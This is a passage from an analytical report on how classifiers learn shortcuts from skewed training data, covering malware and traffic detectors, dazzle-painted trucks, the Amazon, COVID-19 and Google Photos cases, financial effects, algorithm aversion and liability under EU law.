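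One study compared two collections of apps, each with 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones. The malware came from Chinese stores in one collection and from Google Play in the other. The researchers trained classifiers on each collection, using the features of two existing detectors. Recall is the share of malware that a classifier catches.

| Detector and measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
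|---|---|---|
| Drebin, recall | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| Drebin, accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Opseqs, recall | 88.3% | 73.4% |
| Opseqs, accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |

Accuracy barely changes because harmless apps outnumber malware ten to one. Missing another 118 malicious apps, out of 11,000 apps in total, lowers Drebin's accuracy by about one percentage point. The web address of Google Play was among the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app, so the classifier had partly learned to recognize the store. Since the researchers trained new classifiers on the second collection, the table shows how much the mixed sources inflated the scores. A classifier trained on the first collection might do even worse against malware in Google's store, where an app's origin would make it look harmless.

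Their study of programs that identify coders by style separates these two effects. They used 1,632 files by 204 entrants in a programming contest, most of whom paste the same personal template into every solution, including parts they never use. When the researchers deleted the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the classifiers, accuracy fell by only 6 or 7%. The original classifiers had relied heavily on the templates, but the remaining code contained enough evidence to identify most coders. Removing a shortcut from the training data can therefore reduce accuracy much less than a test on the original classifier would suggest.

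Arp and colleagues' evidence on the vulnerability detector VulDeePecker is less convincing. They found buffer sizes that occurred almost only in safe code, such as size 32, where 115 of 116 buffers were in safe snippets. But the detector replaces numbers with generic names before they reach the network, and Arp and colleagues acknowledge that this hides how large a buffer is. The network can therefore hardly have used the sizes directly. A better reason for doubt is that a much simpler classifier, which used only short runs of code, detected 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 81.8% for the network at the same rate of false alarms. The network's score therefore doesn't prove that it learned the structure of the code.

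In a recording of an attack by the Mirai botnet, harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began. At a rate of one false alarm per thousand harmless packets, a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6% of the malicious packets, while a neural network caught 88.2%. The researchers point out that a real attack would probably be a tiny share of the traffic, so a detector that has learned to count packets would miss an intruder who sends few of them.

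### Addresses and timestamps in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the content of internet traffic, so classifiers have to rely on packet headers, timing and other traces to identify an application or malware. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched 19 public data sets for shortcuts in these traces. The data sets cover traffic through virtual private networks (VPNs), malware, and encrypted applications.

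For each field in a packet, they calculated a version of mutual information that corrects for chance:

adjusted *I* = (*I* − expected *I*) / (max(*H*(field), *H*(label)) − expected *I*)

Here *H* is the uncertainty in the field or the label, and expected *I* is the value that random shuffling would produce. The result is about 0 for an unrelated field and 1 for one that matches the label perfectly. The researchers discard fields that hardly vary before ranking the rest. A person then examines the highest-ranked fields and decides which have no meaningful connection to the task. The ranking needs no trained classifier, so it can reveal a skew before training. However, it is poorly suited to finding planted triggers, because a rare trigger scores low.

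Internet addresses and port numbers ranked near the top in all three tasks, and the receiving device's hardware address also ranked high in the malware data. These fields often identify the laboratory that recorded the traffic, just as snow identified the contractor's depot. Raw timestamps were also closely linked to the malware labels, but the link weakened when the researchers used elapsed time instead. They suggest that malware families may have characteristic timing, but the original teams may instead have recorded each family in a separate session.

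Wang and colleagues then blanked out fields in six of the data sets and measured the accuracy of a neural network called NetMamba.

| Data set | All fields | Without addresses and ports | Without server name |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (applications) | 94.7% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (applications) | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN) | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| SurfsharkVPN (VPN) | 96.2% | 94.1% | 97.8% |
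| USTC-TFC2016 (malware) | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Ransomware (malware) | 39.1% | 28.7% | 37.9% |

Accuracy fell on all six data sets when addresses and ports were missing, and a simple decision tree showed the same pattern. The paper claims that removing server names also consistently lowered accuracy, but in its own figures NetMamba did slightly better without them on three data sets.

Most of the drops are small, but they are weak evidence of how the classifiers would do on another network, because the test traffic came from the same recordings as the training traffic. The classifiers could use other traces of the recording in place of the missing addresses. One such trace is the window size, a header field that specifies how much data the receiver will accept. For the same applications, its distribution differed sharply between a fast, stable connection and a slow, unreliable one, while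 packet length barely changed.

Whether a field is a shortcut depends on the task. Wang and colleagues note that a server name can be good evidence of which application someone is using, but weak evidence of malware, because malware operators can change it. A factory with a fixed network might reasonably keep addresses as a feature, but a detector used against intruders should not depend on anything intruders can change as easily as an address.

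### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In the days before June 1, 2026, pictures appeared online of Russian military trucks with bold white stripes or swirls over their dark green paint, even on the wheels. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) compares the pattern to the paint used on British warships in the First World War to confuse submarine crews. The pattern on the trucks is apparently meant to confuse the image-recognition software on Ukrainian drones.

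This weakness differs from the snow rule. The stripes change the vehicle and not the background, so a drone's classifier could fail on a striped truck even if it had learned to ignore scenery. The likely cause is that the training set contains few or no striped trucks. Adding pictures of them might help, but balancing the backgrounds would not. A classifier that relied on green paint to recognize military trucks would also have a shortcut, but nobody outside the drone programs can tell whether any of their classifiers do this.

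Experts expect the paint to have some effect. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the vehicles no longer look like the images developers trained the classifier on. He also expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrain on thousands of new pictures. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said the patterns would affect a detector's performance if its training data lacked them. *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки у "зебру"*, a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN of an article in *The Economist*, makes similar points but also relies on Humphreys, so it adds little independent support.

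No one has published a measurement of the effect. Newdick writes that it is not yet clear whether the paint works, and that it may not affect infrared cameras. The Ukrainian site Defence Express, quoted in Aktuálně.cz's *Proč ruské Kamazy vypadají jako zebry?*, expects the paint to have almost no effect when a human operator makes the decision. Brave1, a Ukrainian defense-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine keeps adapting to new camouflage and that a human authorizes every strike, but gave no details. An American official said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have trouble recognizing a plane with tires on its wings, another Russian countermeasure, but she gave no figures.

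The claim has already grown stronger in retelling, as the tank story did. RFE/RL wrote that zebra patterns "may be able to" mislead some systems, but in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a notice from Humphreys's own Radionavigation Lab, experts "confirm" that they can.

Retraining could also create a new shortcut. Newdick suggests that developers could teach drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. That would work only as long as nothing else has similar stripes. If every striped object in the new training set were a Russian truck, a classifier might learn to recognize the stripes instead of the truck, and a striped decoy could then fool it.

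### What official guidance asks of training data

The NSA guidance deals directly with training data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK helped to write it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced it on May 22 and recommended it to defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Much of the guidance concerns tampering, but it also covers unintentional errors. The table applies its main measures to the toll pictures.

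| Measure | Against tampering | Against the contractor's honest skew |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures | Reveal changes made after signing | No help, because nobody changed the pictures |
| Supplier certifies that the data contain no known compromised material | Some help if the supplier checks | No help, because the contractor could sign truthfully |
| Removing statistical outliers | May remove poisoned examples | May make the skew worse |
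| Combining several models | Helps if the poison reaches only some of them | No help if all of them learn from the same skewed pictures |
| Provenance records | Help trace bad data to their source | Help if they include place and season |
| Complete and checked metadata | May reveal altered records | Let the operator count snow separately for trucks and cars |
| Audits and representative training data | May turn up suspicious batches | Address the skew directly |
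| Monitoring after installation | May reveal a sudden change | Reveals the failure, but only after it starts |

Following the advice on outliers could cause the same problem as keeping only the easiest pictures, because a program might remove the contractor's 50 exceptions as suspicious. An operator should therefore check what the program flags before deleting anything.

NSA's rule of thumb for telling drift from an attack can also mislead. Under the rule, a slow decline in performance suggests that the world is changing, while an abrupt, dramatic change more likely means that someone is trying to compromise the model. A toll camera that had learned to rely on snow would fail within days of the thaw, and an operator who followed the rule might look for an intruder instead of checking the training pictures. The blue disc would cause the opposite mistake of missing an attack, because a few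 undercharged trucks would barely change the overall accuracy.

The NCSC's principles focus more on how the whole system copes when the model is wrong. The NCSC asks designers to plan for both accidental failures and those an adversary causes, and to decide in advance how they would notice a jump in the error rate, since they can't rely on the model to report it. It also suggests controls outside the model, such as fixed rules. At the toll plaza, the system could flag a vehicle for human review if the model classifies it as a car but an axle counter in the road detects three or more axles. This would catch many of the errors caused by snow, a planted disc or an unfamiliar paint scheme, but not those involving two-axle trucks.

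## How does the error turn into financial loss and lost trust?

Suppose the toll operator installs a camera that uses the snow rule. The road carries 100,000 vehicles a day, 10% of them trucks, and the toll is $20 for a truck and $5 for a car. All the figures for this road are invented. Correct billing would bring in $650,000 a day, with $200,000 from trucks and $450,000 from cars.

| | Dry day | Snowy day |
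|---|---|---|
| The camera's answer | Every vehicle is a car | Every vehicle is a truck |
| Vehicles classified correctly | 90% | 10% |
| Total billed | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Who is out of pocket at first | The operator, by $150,000 | Car drivers, by $1.35 million |

On the dry day the camera is 90% accurate, but the operator loses 23% of its revenue. The loss is larger than the error rate because the 10% of vehicles that are misclassified owe 31% of the tolls.

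The operator has to pay back the $1.35 million from the snowy day. If handling each refund costs $2, the 90,000 refunds add $180,000 in costs, which is more than the operator loses on a dry day.

The operator may be able to recover some of the lost truck tolls if it kept the pictures. A worker paid $20 an hour can check 400 pictures in that time, so checking costs 5 cents per picture, or $5,000 for a dry day's traffic. If 60% of the truck owners pay a corrected bill, the operator recovers $90,000 of the $150,000 in lost tolls.

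### What late discovery costs

To repair the classifier, the operator needs the 900 missing training pictures and a test set with 300 pictures from each of the four groups. At $40 each, these 2,100 pictures cost $84,000. Retraining and testing cost another $50,000. If the camera is already in service, the operator has to switch it off for 60 days while staff classify every vehicle by hand, which adds $300,000. The table leaves out any truck tolls the operator recovers later.

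| When the operator finds the fault | Lost tolls | Refund handling | Repair and downtime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | $0 | $0 | $134,000 | $134,000 |
| After one dry day | $150,000 | $0 | $434,000 | $584,000 |
| After 30 dry days | $4.5 million | $0 | $434,000 | $4.9 million |
| After 240 dry days and one snowy day | $36 million | $180,000 | $434,000 | $36.6 million |

Fixing the classifier before installation costs less than the tolls lost on one dry day. Undercharged truckers rarely complain, so a camera installed in April could lose money until the first snowfall in December, as in the last row of the table.

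An operator who checked its totals would probably notice sooner, since a road that normally carries 10,000 trucks a day would suddenly have none. The error is harder to notice when a classifier uses both snow and shape. The earlier example with graded evidence missed 45% of trucks on dry road, which would cost $67,500 a day on this road. It would still bill thousands of trucks, so a manager might blame the shortfall on slow business. After 67 days, the losses would match those from 30 days of the pure snow rule.

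### Projects that failed before use

A training-data selection error can waste money even if nobody uses the classifier. The best-known example involved resumes instead of pictures. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from ten years of resumes sent to the company, mostly by men. By 2015, Amazon realized that the programs did not rate men and women alike for technical jobs. They marked down resumes that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women's colleges, and they favored verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed".

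Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally. Dastin's sources said the programs could still find other ways to discriminate.

Five anonymous people familiar with the project described the cause, and there is no public figure for the cost. The team grew to about a dozen people, and Amazon disbanded it by the start of 2017, so the project probably took no more than 36 person-years of labor. Amazon kept a much-reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, so some of that work remained useful.

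It is also unclear how much of this cost came from the skewed resumes. The same people said that the programs often recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs, and that Amazon shut the project down when the results were almost random. Amazon might have abandoned the tool even if it had treated men and women alike. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations. The report does not show that any applicant lost a job because of the tool.

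Research on COVID-19 is a larger example of wasted work, and its selection error is easier to identify. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed models built to diagnose the disease or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020, examined 61 in detail and judged that none of the models had potential clinical use.

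Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison group from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five. A model distinguishing adults with COVID-19 from small children without it can score well by recognizing children. Roberts and colleagues also cite a test in which other researchers removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which public collection an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92, and it diagnosed COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. These findings are consistent with the X-ray experiments described earlier.

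Most of the 61 papers could not have detected such a problem, because 47 tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported a test on outside data, but one of those tests inadvertently used data that the model had also been trained on.

The researchers lost time and missed an opportunity to help doctors in an emergency. The review doesn't estimate the financial value of either loss, and it doesn't report harm to patients. Selection errors explain only part of the failure. Of the 319 papers the reviewers read in full, 258 failed an earlier quality check, mostly because they did not document their methods well enough. Many of the remaining papers had other flaws, such as too few patients.

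### A feature that stayed off for eight years

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. A couple of months later, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labeled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologized and stopped the app from applying that label to anything. According to a WIRED report archived in the AI Incident Database, Google confirmed it had also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

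The block was still in place eight years later, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). When reporters searched 44 pictures, Google Photos recognized most animals but returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. A Google spokesman said the benefit of those labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. Apple's app also returned nothing for these animals, and Apple would not say why.

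Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told the newspaper that the company had trained it on too few photographs of Black people and had not asked enough employees to try the feature before release. Their explanation is plausible, but Google has not published the training data or an analysis of the error. The employees did not say how the shortage of photographs could have led to the error, but if nearly all the training pictures labeled as people showed light skin, the classifier could have learned to use skin color to tell people from apes.

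There is no public figure for lost sales or customers. The documented consequences are an apology, a missing feature and the continuing effort to avoid a repeat. Google confirmed that its block was linked to the incident, but the block does not show that the technology stayed equally bad for eight years. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer-vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could now tell people from other primates but did not want to risk their reputations.

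Collecting better data can create problems of its own. In 2019, Google tried to improve face recognition on its phones by adding more people with dark skin to the data. The New York Times writes that Google's contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students for the face scans, which Google executives called "very disturbing". By contrast, internal testing reportedly showed that Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and Google fixed the fault before customers had access to the product.

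### Why Zillow is a different case

The largest loss often associated with a faulty prediction model involved house prices. Zillow, an American property website, bought, renovated and sold homes through Zillow Offers. Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing the service and cutting about 25% of its workforce. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, for a total of $544 million to $569 million.

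The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) put the operation's quarterly loss at more than $380 million, while Zillow's accounts show a pre-tax loss of $422 million for the division in the same quarter. The lower figure matches a measure in the accounts that excludes interest, depreciation and share-based pay.

Chief executive Rich Barton blamed the closure on home prices that were far harder to forecast than Zillow had anticipated. The shareholder letter quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* gives a second reason, that the service would have needed too much capital to become consistently profitable. Neither explanation includes a skewed choice of training examples.

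Drift is the closest match among the faults described earlier, because the pandemic changed the housing market while Zillow was buying homes, but blaming drift would still be a guess about the model. Zillow could have lost money even with well-chosen training data, since sellers are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. The case shows how much a company can lose by acting on bad predictions at scale, but it should not be included in an estimate of what training-data selection errors cost.

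### What happens to share prices

To estimate how an incident affects a company's value, researchers often use an event study. They predict how the share would have moved without the incident, usually from the movement of the whole market, and add up the differences over the days around it:

cumulative abnormal return = sum over the days of (actual return − expected return)

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found a negative effect on company value. This is evidence that investors react to such failures. But AI service failures are a much broader category than selection errors, so the average effect cannot be used to estimate the financial loss from a classifier that learned to rely on image backgrounds.

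*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger loss, an average abnormal return of −21.04%. However, the sample has only five companies, all American, so one collapse can account for most of the average. For example, if one share fell 90% and the other four fell 3.8% each, the average would be exactly −21.04%. The other companies in the industry lost an average of only 0.13% over three days.

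Single cases are even harder to interpret. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) mentions that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than $100 billion in market value around the time that criticism of its readiness in AI grew. The timing does not prove that the criticism caused the whole fall, and the case has no documented connection to skewed training data.

Investors may also value a company less before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied American companies outside the technology industry after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used environmental, social and governance ratings to measure how well each company managed social risks. Over two weeks, the stocks of companies with low ratings returned about 4 percentage points less than those of companies with high ratings, after controlling for how much each company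 stood to gain from AI. The difference was larger among companies more exposed to AI.

In their model, a possible AI failure reduces a company's value in two ways:

value = (normal profit − probability of failure × expected loss) / (usual required return + extra return for the risk)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the toll operator normally earns $50 million a year and investors require a return of 8%. The company is worth $625 million. A 2% chance each year of losing $36 million lowers expected annual profit by $0.72 million, which reduces the company's value to $616 million. If investors also demand an extra 0.2 percentage points of return, the value falls to about $601 million. The higher required return costs the owners about $15 million, compared with $9 million for the expected loss.

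Ceccarelli and Wang found some support for this second effect. After the release of ChatGPT, options that pay out after a large fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for companies with low ratings, while analysts' profit forecasts for these companies did not diverge from those for the others. But the release was not a failure, and it changed investors' expectations about AI in many ways. The strongest link was with ratings for privacy and data security, which have little to do with errors in selecting a classifier's training data.

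McLemore, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found that bank holding companies that invested more in AI had higher operational losses per dollar of assets, mainly from external fraud, problems with clients and system failures. The relationship was stronger at banks with weaker risk management. This is broader evidence than a handful of famous cases, but McLemore did not link the losses to faults in training data.

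### Why few of the costs are public

Companies rarely report such failures themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched AI incidents with companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. Filings from both before and after the incident were available for 1,901 incidents. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of these, and only 1% led to a change in the filings that mentioned the specific incident.

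The companies did better at disclosing general types of risk. In 67% of cases where an AI system failed, made an error or came under attack, the filings covered that type of risk. Such a disclosure may be only a general statement that AI makes mistakes. Investors would not learn from it that a toll camera had been trained on trucks in snow.

American companies have to disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A $36 million loss could be important at a small toll company and trivial at a large one. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found smaller share-price reactions when companies had disclosed the relevant AI risks beforehand. This could mean that investors had already allowed for the risk, or that companies that disclose more also manage their systems better.

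The public record is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often selection errors cost money, or how much.

### Trust after people see a mistake

When The New York Times told Alciné in 2023 that Google had not fully solved the problem, he said he would "forever have no faith in this A.I." One man's reaction to an insult isn't evidence of how customers generally behave, but experiments have found that people quickly lose confidence in algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

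*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In three, participants predicted how well business students would do, and in the other two, how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. They could earn money for accurate predictions and had to choose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a human, usually themselves. In four of the studies, the researchers varied whether participants first saw the results of the model, the human, both or neither.

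The model was better in every study, and in the airline task its average error was about half that of the participants. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, apparently because they had seen it make mistakes. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better than the human, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. But in the smaller airline study, the effect was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model do better.

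Participants also rated their confidence from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The averages below are calculated from the group means in the four studies that varied what people saw.

| Study | Confidence in the model, results not seen | Confidence in the model, results seen | Confidence in the human, results not seen | Confidence in the human, results seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model or self | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
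| Airlines, smaller study | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Airlines, larger study | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Students, model or another person | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

People began with more confidence in the model than in the human. Seeing the model's results significantly lowered their confidence in it in all four studies. Seeing the human's larger errors significantly lowered their confidence in the human in only one.

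People are right to distrust a toll camera that relies on snow, whereas distrusting these models is a mistake because they outperform every available human. The experiments are more relevant once the camera's classifier has been repaired. A manager who remembers the incorrect bills might keep paying staff to check every vehicle, at $5,000 a day or about $1.8 million a year, even if the new classifier makes fewer errors than the staff do.

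It is uncertain how well the results apply to drivers. Participants chose a forecaster with a small bonus at stake, whereas a driver who has paid four times the correct toll may have no other road to take. Classifying a car as a truck because of snow may also seem a more foolish mistake than making an inaccurate forecast. None of the five studies followed real customers over time, so they do not show how long the distrust lasts or whether a refund would restore trust.

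Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. The toll operator could let staff correct doubtful classifications before the bills go out. That might make staff more willing to use the repaired camera, and it would cost much less than checking all 100,000 vehicles by hand.

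## Who is legally answerable when the classifier fails?

The contractor photographed the vehicles for the toll camera, a developer trained the classifier on the pictures, and the operator installed it. None of them is legally liable simply because the classifier learned to rely on snow. Someone has to show a broken rule, an injury, unfair treatment or a false claim, and who is liable depends on which of these they show.

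| Ground | Who is usually liable | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a data-quality rule | The developer, sometimes the operator | The data or tests fell short of the rule, even if nobody was harmed |
| Defective product | The manufacturer, or the maker of a defective component | A defect, a recognized kind of damage, and a link between them, but not carelessness |
| Negligence | Anyone who owed the victim care | A lack of reasonable care that caused the harm |
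| Discrimination | Usually the company that uses the classifier | Worse treatment or results for a protected group |
| Unfair practice (US consumer law) | Usually the company that uses the classifier | Substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh |
| False claim about performance | Whoever made the claim, usually the seller | The claim was false, misleading or unsupported |

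A contractor that only supplies pictures mainly risks a claim from its customer. If the contract asked for 500 pictures of trucks and 500 of cars, all correctly labeled, and the contractor delivered them, the customer may have no claim.

### The European data duties

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties for systems it calls high-risk on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An operator that has a camera developed and runs it under its own brand can therefore be the provider.

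The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting in which people will use the system. The provider's data practices must cover where the data came from, the provider's assumptions about what the data represent, and any gaps that would prevent compliance.

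If this article applied to the toll camera, the contractor's pictures would probably fail the requirement about the setting, because the camera has to work in July and only 25 of the pictures show trucks on dry road. A provider might still argue that the set is "sufficiently representative", since half the pictures show trucks and half show snow. Article 10 sets no minimum number and does not expressly require counts of each label against each background. But it requires "appropriate statistical properties", which a regulator could reasonably read to include the link between snow and trucks. The article also covers test data, so a random held-out test set from the same depot and town would have the same fault.

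The duty to look for bias is narrower, covering only biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Confusing trucks with cars has none of these effects if it only results in a wrong toll, but it could endanger people if the classifier is used to decide which vehicles may cross a weak bridge.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. A classifier that works in January and fails in July would have trouble meeting the consistency requirement. The European Commission's *Article 15* page also lists measures against data poisoning, where appropriate, and a duty to declare the system's accuracy, and how the provider measured it, in the instructions for use. But the article does not explicitly require the provider to declare worst-group accuracy. A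 provider could truthfully declare 95% accuracy on a random test without telling the buyer how the classifier performs on trucks on dry road. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they say had received little attention.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators can fine providers, importers, distributors and deployers (organizations that use a system). The list does not include companies that only sell photographs. Under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone who suspects a breach may complain to the national market surveillance authority. The authority can then act before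 anyone is hurt, but a fine does not compensate victims.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The law firm Cooley identifies this law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the duties will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products.

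### Which vehicle classifiers the duties cover

| Use of the classifier | Do Articles 10 and 15 apply? | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a toll | Probably not | None |
| Safety component in the management of road traffic | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety component in a type-approved car or truck | Not directly | Depends on future vehicle rules |
| Safety component in certain other regulated products | Yes, if the product needs an outside assessment | August 2, 2028 |
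| Exclusively military use | No | None |

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic because, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, their failure could endanger lives and health and seriously disrupt social and economic activity. A camera that only decides between a $5 and a $20 toll is hard to describe as a safety component, even if its errors lose a lot of money. The same classifier would probably qualify if the operator used it to keep heavy trucks out of a tunnel. The Commission's guidelines on these categories are still a draft, so borderline cases remain uncertain.

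A separate rule covers AI in products. According to *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, an AI safety component is high-risk if the product falls under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I and that law requires a third-party assessment before sale. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and trucks that need type approval, the official certification of a vehicle model, because their laws are in a different part of the annex. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle laws. A braking system that recognizes trucks may therefore eventually be subject to similar data requirements, but neither of the Omnibus dates determines when that would happen.

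The Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, such as a classifier trained on radar pictures of tanks for an army, or the software on a military drone. If a company adapted the tank classifier for a road authority, the exclusion would not cover the civilian version.

### When a defective classifier injures someone

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation. It covers type-approved vehicles and other products, and it expressly counts software as a product. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, says this includes AI systems and software that customers use as an online service. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

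Sources differ by a day on when the new directive starts to apply. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summary says it applies to products marketed "after 9 December 2026". The old directive continues to apply to products marketed before that date, so a product first sold on December 9 would have come under neither. A correction published on May 7, 2026 closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

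Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so a person who sues a private company has to rely on national law. If a country misses the deadline, victims there may have to use the older rules until it adopts the new ones.

The directive does not help drivers who were overcharged, because it covers only death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. The toll operator could not use it to recover lost tolls either, because only natural persons can claim. Both would need another basis for a claim, such as a contract.

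Suppose instead that a driver-assistance system learned to recognize trucks partly by snow, and that on a dry road in July it fails to brake for a truck and the driver is injured. The driver has to prove that the system was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider reasonably foreseeable use, which surely includes driving near trucks in July.

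A driver cannot inspect the training pictures, so the directive helps her in two ways. First, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the evidence in an easily understandable form, such as a table of training pictures by vehicle type and weather instead of a million image files. Second, the directive establishes presumptions in her favor, each of which the company may rebut.

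| Situation | What the court presumes | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | It withholds its test results for dry roads |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | The brakes do not meet a legal standard |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | The car drives into a plainly visible truck |
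| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | A crash follows from a failure to brake |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Experts cannot establish which cue the network used |

A breach of the AI Act's data duties under Article 10 might trigger the presumption about safety rules, if courts accept that those duties protect against the injury the claimant suffered. But the directive starts to apply almost a year before the earliest of the Act's new dates. Until that later date, a claimant cannot cite a breach of Article 10 and would have to rely on disclosure or one of the other presumptions.

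### Can the manufacturer blame the pictures?

The car's manufacturer would be liable for the whole system, and the classifier's developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component. An injured person can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is also liable. A company that substantially modifies a system outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it or puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. Retraining a classifier on new pictures could count as a substantial modification if it changes the system's performance in a way the original maker had not foreseen and raises the risk.

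The liability of a supplier who sold the training photographs is less clear. The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items, but only if they are integrated into the product or connected to it. The photographs shaped the network's internal numbers but are not in the finished program, so the supplier has a reasonable argument that they are not a component. In any case, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that the supplier was partly at fault. It has to pay the victim first and then try to recover the money from the supplier, probably under their contract.

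A developer that followed its customer's instructions has a better defence. The maker of a component is not liable if it proves that the product's design, or the product manufacturer's instructions, caused the defect. If the car company told the developer to train only on the company's winter pictures, the car company could bear the loss.

Manufacturers can also try to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so the company's own ignorance is not enough. This defence looks weak for a cue such as snow, because researchers published the wolf and husky experiment in 2016 and the camera-trap results in 2018, and a test with trucks on dry road would have revealed the problem. It might work for a cue that no existing method could have found, though EU member states may keep or introduce laws that rule the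 defence out.

A classifier that learned to rely on snow was already defective when it was sold, so arguing that the defect appeared later would not help the manufacturer. The manufacturer is also liable for faults caused by later updates if the software is still within its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

The directive leaves national negligence and contract law in place, so an operator that is not a manufacturer can still be liable under those laws. An operator that ignored a hundred complaints about summer errors might be negligent even if it had no part in training the classifier. In the United States, state law mostly governs product liability and negligence, so the rules vary. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which makes a contract more useful to an overcharged driver or an operator with missing tolls.

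### Rite Aid and untested face recognition

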